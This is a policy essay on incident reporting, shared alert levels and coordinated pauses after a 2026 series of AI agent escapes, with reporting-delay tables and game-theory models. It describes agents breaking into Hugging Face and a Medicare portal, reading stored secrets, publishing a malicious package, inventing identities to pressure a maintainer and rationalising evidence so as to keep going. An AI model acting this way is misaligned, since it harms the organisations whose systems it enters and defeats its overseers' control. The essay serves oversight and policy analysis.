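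California and the European Union have binding reporting rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is much narrower than the federal one, and loss of control generally counts only if it injures or kills someone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A U.S. Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

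### Two delays before Washington hears

Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, but most of the delay can come before then. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company did not detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar, and told the police in early October.

The 15-minute limit for nuclear plants works because somebody is always watching the instruments. An equally short deadline for AI developers would do little unless they also had to monitor their agents and read the results promptly, and monitoring is currently voluntary. A rule could set one time limit for reviewing an agent's actions on outside systems and another for reporting the findings.

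Companies may also decide it is safer to say nothing. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

A simple model shows how this affects near misses. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R, in lawsuits, new restrictions and bad publicity. If it stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays a larger amount F. Considering only its own costs, the company should report when

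qF > R.

If reporting an incident cost a company $10 million (R), for example, and the incident had a 20% chance of coming out anyway, the penalty for hiding it (F) would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting worthwhile. A near miss inside the company's own network might have only a 2% chance of coming out, so F would have to exceed $500 million. If the government lowered the cost of reporting to $2 million, these thresholds would fall to $10 million and $100 million. Threats of punishment therefore work best for incidents that outsiders would probably have discovered, while companies that report near misses need some protection.

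In November the Force apparently moved in that direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, reports that the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would disclose critical incidents. It cites one unnamed official, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, the policy makes sense, but its wording needs to assure companies that an agency won't act in the thirteenth month on a report made in the eleventh. Companies could still face private lawsuits, since the advice concerns federal regulators.

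Protection should cover a developer's report but not the conduct it describes. A developer that carelessly left an agent on the open internet should not escape all responsibility by reporting it to the US government. Otherwise, reporting would become an easy substitute for containment.

### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement that came before the Force is just one page long. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It has four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and CBS News describe:

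1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside firm audits the company.
4. The board of directors reviews the results.

The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

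Each of the four layers operates within one company, or between a company and a firm it works with. They could reveal that a developer is neglecting its own rules, and a good auditor might make the developer's incident reports more believable. None of them requires Google to act when OpenAI's auditor finds a serious fault.

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to agree on a single severity score or a list of steps that they would all take after a serious warning. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a working group on the accord, so officials could put this on the agenda without new legislation. Any such agreement would not cover companies that did not sign the accord.

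Officials may also get warnings from a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government examines the most advanced models before their public release. These tests could reveal a danger before any incident occurs, but only in models that companies submit, and they come too late for accidents that happen during training.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role would have or whether it would include setting safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. This was still unclear after the first meeting. The Force's members are influential enough that companies have good reason to answer their calls, but influence is a poor substitute for a known power to declare an alert. A company that receives a request from Clayton can't be sure its competitors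 will comply, or even that they received the same request.

### Sending warnings back out

Michael's system is meant to carry information from companies to the government, but a shared alert would also have to carry it from the government to other companies. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop in May, distinguishes these two functions. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that they can learn from each other and prevent harm.

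More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on incident management, and NIST announced the resulting report on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Participants discussed common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Without these, an official cannot tell whether two companies are describing the same fault.

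MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond. If so, a warning that has to pass from an engineer to a lawyer, then to the Pentagon, and then to five other companies will often come too late to stop the first incident. It could still prevent a second incident at another company if the recipients know beforehand what to switch off.

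NIST plans to revise its general guide to handling computer security incidents. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST also wants to set up a community of practitioners who would exchange lessons and might hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. Exercises would be a cheap way to discover conflicting plans like those the American terrorism drills revealed.

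Warnings between countries are at an earlier stage. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a commentary in Eurasia Review, calls for a standard record of each near miss, listing the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what effects it had. Such a record would be useful to the planned US–China channel for AI incidents. A message saying only "Our agent has behaved unexpectedly" would leave Beijing guessing, much as the unexplained American alert of 1973 did Moscow. Britain has placed an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5, alongside its terrorism centre. If the new centre published a threat level, as is done for terrorism, companies would learn how worried its analysts were but would not be obliged to do anything.

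### Which parts of a ladder exist

| Part | In place by December 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | State and EU laws; the Force's demand | A federal rule for control incidents with deadlines and penalties |
| Common definitions | Control incident and near miss | A shared severity score; a clear meaning for "significant" |
| Declaring authority | Company leaders for their own models; the Force as federal coordinator | Anyone entitled to change the readiness of all developers |
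| Planned actions | Company safeguards; advice on shutting down and investigating | Steps that several developers have promised to take together |
| Standing down | Checks before a company restarts its agents | A rule for ending a shared alert |

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has escaped from a test through a flaw in software that the developer's competitors also use. If the developer follows the October practices, it stops the agent, pauses similar ones, saves the evidence and tells the owners of any systems the agent reached. Because the Force insists on it, the developer also reports the escape to the US government, perhaps the same day.

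Officials then know that the other developers may have the same flaw. They can phone those developers, and CISA can publish a notice. Each developer must decide whether to interrupt its own work, which might mean losing days of an expensive training run while a competitor carries on. Some would probably check for the flaw at once, since they don't want their own agents to escape. They are less likely to all pause, because each has little reason to do so unless it expects the others to, as in the earlier example of six organisations.

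Clayton could ask for a pause, but he would have to work out its terms that day. He would need to decide whether it covered training as well as testing, whether a company that had already fixed the flaw could carry on, and what evidence would be enough to end it. The companies' lawyers would want to know whether competitors could legally agree to stop work. The signatories could settle all of this in advance, at the meetings they have promised to hold.

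## Testing a shared AI scale on the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026 it emerged that AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Some of the developers had taken months to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused part of their work, but each set its own terms and announced its pause only after it had begun. A shared alert ladder could have made all four developers search their records as soon as one of them found a problem. It would have done much less about the initial delay in noticing, and it could not have stopped a company that expected to gain by continuing while its rivals paused.

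### What the models did

Most of the incidents happened while developers were testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. Developers run these tests without some of the usual safeguards because they want to see what a model can do.

The largest incident involved OpenAI. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately on very hard tests but began leaving one another messages and looking for answers on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials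 from the company's security monitoring tool.

Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in an Irregular test in May, and a Meta model hacked one company.

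*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies IST's warning scale to the summer's incidents. It describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which had deliberately given its agents internet access. A Claude agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

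The Australian incident began with a research task, not a cyber test. OpenAI had asked the model to find out from published statistics how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. The company found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian government sites, with less serious results.

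| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the three Claude incidents |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems; OpenAI agents hack RubyGems, a service that distributes software |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 18 June | An OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents; staff let the test continue |
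| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, traces the break-in to its own agents and says so publicly |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic stops its cyber tests, finds the three incidents, notifies those affected and publishes |
| Late July | Irregular tells all four developers about incidents in its tests |
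| 4–5 August | The UK institute reports its incident; Meta confirms its own |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the Medicare incident internally |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces a training pause |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 18 September | Google confirms the Gemini incidents |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the Medicare incident |

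The RubyGems date is from Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, and the date of Irregular's warnings is from Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

### Where the time went

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government. The widely quoted figure of 84 days (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*) is the time from 18 June to 10 September. But the first date is the American date of the access and the second is the Australian date of the email, so the true interval was 83 days.

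The difference is trivial, but the length of the delay is not, given how fast AI has been advancing. Researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, then in 84 days it grows by a factor of

2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6.

By the time Services Australia heard about the model, the best models might have been handling tasks 60% longer than when that model entered the portal.

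For up to 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI did not know about the incident either. It then waited another 29 days before giving notice, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice still contained a mistake that OpenAI had to correct. Its email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A nuclear plant's operator, by contrast, has to notify the authorities within minutes and correct mistakes later.

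The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't read the message for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. A contact list agreed in advance would have saved most of that time and cost almost nothing.

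| Incident | Days until the developer knew | Further days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April | 85–114 | 6 |
| Gemini, May | 61–91 | 49 |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Up to 55 | 43 |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 | 1 |

Ranges appear where the companies have not given the exact day of an incident. In every case, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. A rule requiring prompt reports would shorten only the delays in the last column.

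An alert could shorten the other delay, because a developer that knows what to look for can find old incidents quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. It told Irregular on 27 July. By the end of the month Irregular had told Google about Gemini, and OpenAI's own review later found the Medicare incident. OpenAI's detection of strange activity on 19 July therefore led, directly or indirectly, to most of the other discoveries.

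This informal chain worked fairly well once it started, but it could have started much earlier. In late May, about three weeks before the Medicare incident, an OpenAI team saw its agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An industry-wide alert scale would have helped in May or June only if OpenAI's own staff had first recognised that they had something to report.

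Even a determined search can miss incidents. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had entered real systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs it had overlooked. It had gone unnoticed for at least six months, and at the assumed rate, task length would almost triple in that time. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An alert that calls for record checks should therefore specify which records companies must check.

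### Who paused what

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and added that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks.

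Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It restarted most of this work after adding an automatic monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, but kept some of the riskiest training paused until staff could review it. Fortune reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026).

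Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Google, by contrast, saw no need to disclose its incidents publicly, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, but the public learned of the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta had likewise confirmed its incident after a news report, according to Fortune (2026).

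In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

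These pauses were probably expensive, but they differed in scope, and each company decided on its own when to resume. Neither could plan around the other's pause. Anthropic's staff learned of OpenAI's two-week pause from a public post, and OpenAI's staff could not read until 31 August that Anthropic had also paused some training.

### Three readings of the same scale

IST's researchers left the current level open in February, but on 6 August they put the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at level 2 out of 5. They did so because the behaviour had moved from testing into the real world and the incidents all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

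The next table applies the criteria to the 2026 incidents at three dates. It leaves out older ones such as Replit's deleted database.

| Date | Case for a low level | Case for a high level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Level 1: the public knew only of findings from research | Level 3: four sets of incidents at three developers already showed a pattern |
| 6 August | Level 1: every incident took place in a test | Level 4: one agent displayed three indicators in a single case |
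| 30 September | Level 2: most of the new reports described incidents from before August | Level 4: incidents at four developers, affecting companies and government systems, were widespread |

In June the difference came from secrecy. Someone with access to every developer's records could have seen Claude, Gemini and two groups of OpenAI agents enter outside systems, but nobody had that access. The developers did not yet know about most of it. A public scale based on publicly known incidents would have stayed low while the behaviour became more common.

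By August the facts were public, and the disagreement would have been about how to read the criteria. IST was right to reject the reading that level 1 covers anything seen only in controlled tests, because a test that reaches a real company's database is no longer controlled.

IST's choice of level 2 over level 3 is harder to defend. Two indicators in the same system are a criterion for level 3, and IST found two in the Hugging Face case, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. Three indicators are a criterion for level 4, and IST found three in the UK case, unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Level 2 makes sense only if meeting one criterion is not enough for a higher level, and IST has not said how many must be met. IST also slightly changed the wording for level 2, which in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report covers isolated production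 incidents *or* several research findings pointing to the same indicator. The August post joins the two conditions with "and".

Level 3 fits September best, because by then the incidents showed a consistent pattern across developers and kinds of task. But the Gemini, RubyGems and Medicare incidents had all happened before IST assigned level 2. Raising the level in September would have signaled that more was known, as Japan's upgrade of Fukushima did, but many people would have thought AI had become more dangerous that month.

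The number of developers involved also overstates the evidence. In August, IST asked whether incidents at two leading labs meant that models had crossed a shared capability threshold. Two more labs soon joined the list, but they add less support than they seem to, because Irregular describes the breaches in its tests of all four developers' models as a single issue. The breaches are partly one mistake counted four times, like the matching screens in the NORAD false alarm of 1979. The Hugging Face, Medicare and UK incidents are better evidence of a pattern, since they did not depend on Irregular's error.

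A level is useful only if it changes what people do. IST wanted level 2 to prompt policymakers and developers to pay attention and ask questions, starting with who else the agents had affected. That was the right question, because OpenAI found the Medicare incident within days. If level 2 had required every developer to search its records and report the results within, say, two weeks, the Australian government might have known about the incident by late August.

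### A game between two companies

The pauses of 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop work without knowing what its rivals will do. A simple game shows when a company would keep working instead, and what an alert could add. Two companies each decide whether to pause some risky training. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives the payoff to the company choosing the row.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
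|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 3 |

Both companies do better if both pause (5 each) than if both continue (3 each). But a company that pauses alone gets nothing, because it loses ground and the danger remains. Let *q* be the probability that the other company will pause. Pausing then pays 5q on average, and continuing pays 4q + 3(1 − q), which is 3 + q. Pausing is the better choice when

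5q > 3 + q, or q > 3/4.

Suppose each company thinks the probability *q* that the other will pause is 60%. The expected value of pausing is 3 and of continuing is 3.6, so both continue, even though both would prefer a joint pause. A trusted alert can solve this problem. If both companies have promised to pause at a certain alert level, and each has good reason to think the other will keep its promise, declaring that level can raise *q* above 75%.

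The evidence behind the alert may also make continuing less attractive. If it lowers the payoff from 3 to 1 when both continue, the required confidence falls to 50%. A declaring authority that can show the companies its evidence therefore needs less blind trust from them.

If a pause is worthwhile only when all four developers join, each must be more than 75% sure that the other three will all pause. If a developer thinks the others' choices are independent, it must be about 91% sure of each one.

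Now suppose that continuing alone pays 6 instead of 4, perhaps because the company expects to take a decisive lead. Continuing pays 3 + 3q on average, which is more than 5q for every possible value of *q*. Even a company that is certain its rival will pause does better by carrying on, so no alert is enough without enforcement. A penalty *f* for continuing during an alert changes the condition to

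q > (3 − f)/2.

A penalty of 1.5 brings the required confidence back to 75%, and a penalty above 3 makes pausing the better choice whatever the other company does.

Much therefore depends on which set of payoffs is closer to the truth, and the incidents are only weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without any promise from a rival, so pausing alone cannot have been as bad for them as the table's payoff of zero. But their pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of their work and let them repair faults they would have had to fix anyway. Nobody tried a six-month pause with no particular fault to fix, which would have been much more like the game.

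Promises also do little good if companies cannot check them. Anthropic has said that pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable". The summer's pauses did badly by that standard, because outsiders could not see when they began or exactly what they covered.

### Objections to a shared scale

A shared scale needs indicators that everyone accepts, and the developers could not agree on what their own models had done. Google did not regard the Gemini incidents as misalignment. Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written. When its researchers replayed the malicious package case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.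 The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The scale should use an indicator that does not depend on the model's motives, such as whether an agent gained access to a system without the owner's permission. The owner can often check this in its own logs. Nuclear crews classify accidents by symptoms for the same reason. All the main incidents would count, including Google's. This indicator would not detect a dangerous model that has not yet acted, so the scale would also need capability tests.

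People who see a warning sign may also be reluctant to declare it, as when OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. Reporting an incident also exposes a company to legal risk, as when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. This is a strong objection to any ladder that relies on a company's leaders to volunteer bad news. The best reply is to make action the default. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A shared ladder could use the same rule for notifying other developers. It would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable at a level that requires only easy precautions. But the monitoring needs substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about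 20% of what the monitored models use.

The alert level might also never fall, and IST's criteria do nothing to prevent that. The companies' own pauses ended because they depended on repairs that somebody could check. Anthropic's earlier work on its defences had strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to normal work. An alert over Irregular's tests could have ended when every developer had searched its records and confirmed that the connection was closed. Such conditions work for a specific fault, but a general alert about the pace of AI has no comparable end point and would need an expiry date, so that somebody had to justify each extension.

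An alert could even lead rivals to speed up. A company that hears of a pause may see a chance to catch up, and a foreign government may suspect that the pause is a cover for secret work, much as Soviet analysts suspected a NATO exercise in 1983. In the game, this is the change from 4 to 6. The risk is greatest at the highest alert levels and small at the lowest, where searching old records gives nobody a lead. This is a good reason to keep pauses rare, to include as many leading developers as possible, and to tell foreign governments what an alert is for when it is declared.

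A detailed public warning could help attackers exploit a flaw before others have fixed it, but without details other developers cannot tell whether they have the same flaw. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. The reports did not include the Medicare incident, although the company had known about it for a month. OpenAI puts cases affecting outside organisations on what it calls its "Slow Track", although it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the affected organisation, the government and other developers privately and immediately, and to give the public the details after the repairs are done. This requires trust in whoever holds the information, and a government that used it to favour one company would soon stop receiving it.

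These objections don't rule out a shared scale, but together they favour a modest one. Its lower levels could require developers to search their records and share what they find. Reluctance and rivalry are much harder to overcome at a level that requires everyone to stop training.

### The dispute over slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the incidents by calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees, wanted more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic distinguishes this from pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Industry-wide coordination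 is meant to prevent a race in which each developer cuts corners for fear that the others will.

This is essentially the argument of the two-company game, and it is a good one if the payoffs are roughly right. But the people making it run competing companies, and an agreed slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers. An outside body that checks compliance would ease the suspicion that this is their motive, particularly if it could also decide when the slowdown ends.

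Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since both companies acted alone when they had a fault to repair. His argument is weaker for faults that companies share. Meta's incident happened in a test by Irregular, which had the same problem with three of Meta's competitors, and a delay at one company doesn't protect the others.

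President Trump's objection was broader. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and preferred to let companies police themselves under the voluntary White House accord. A government that expects large benefits from AI, or fears that a foreign rival will get them first, will put a high cost on any pause. Under the cost-loss rule, it should therefore require a higher probability of disaster before declaring a pause. The rule does not justify refusing cheaper measures, such as requiring a developer that learns its model has broken into a system to phone the system's owner that day.
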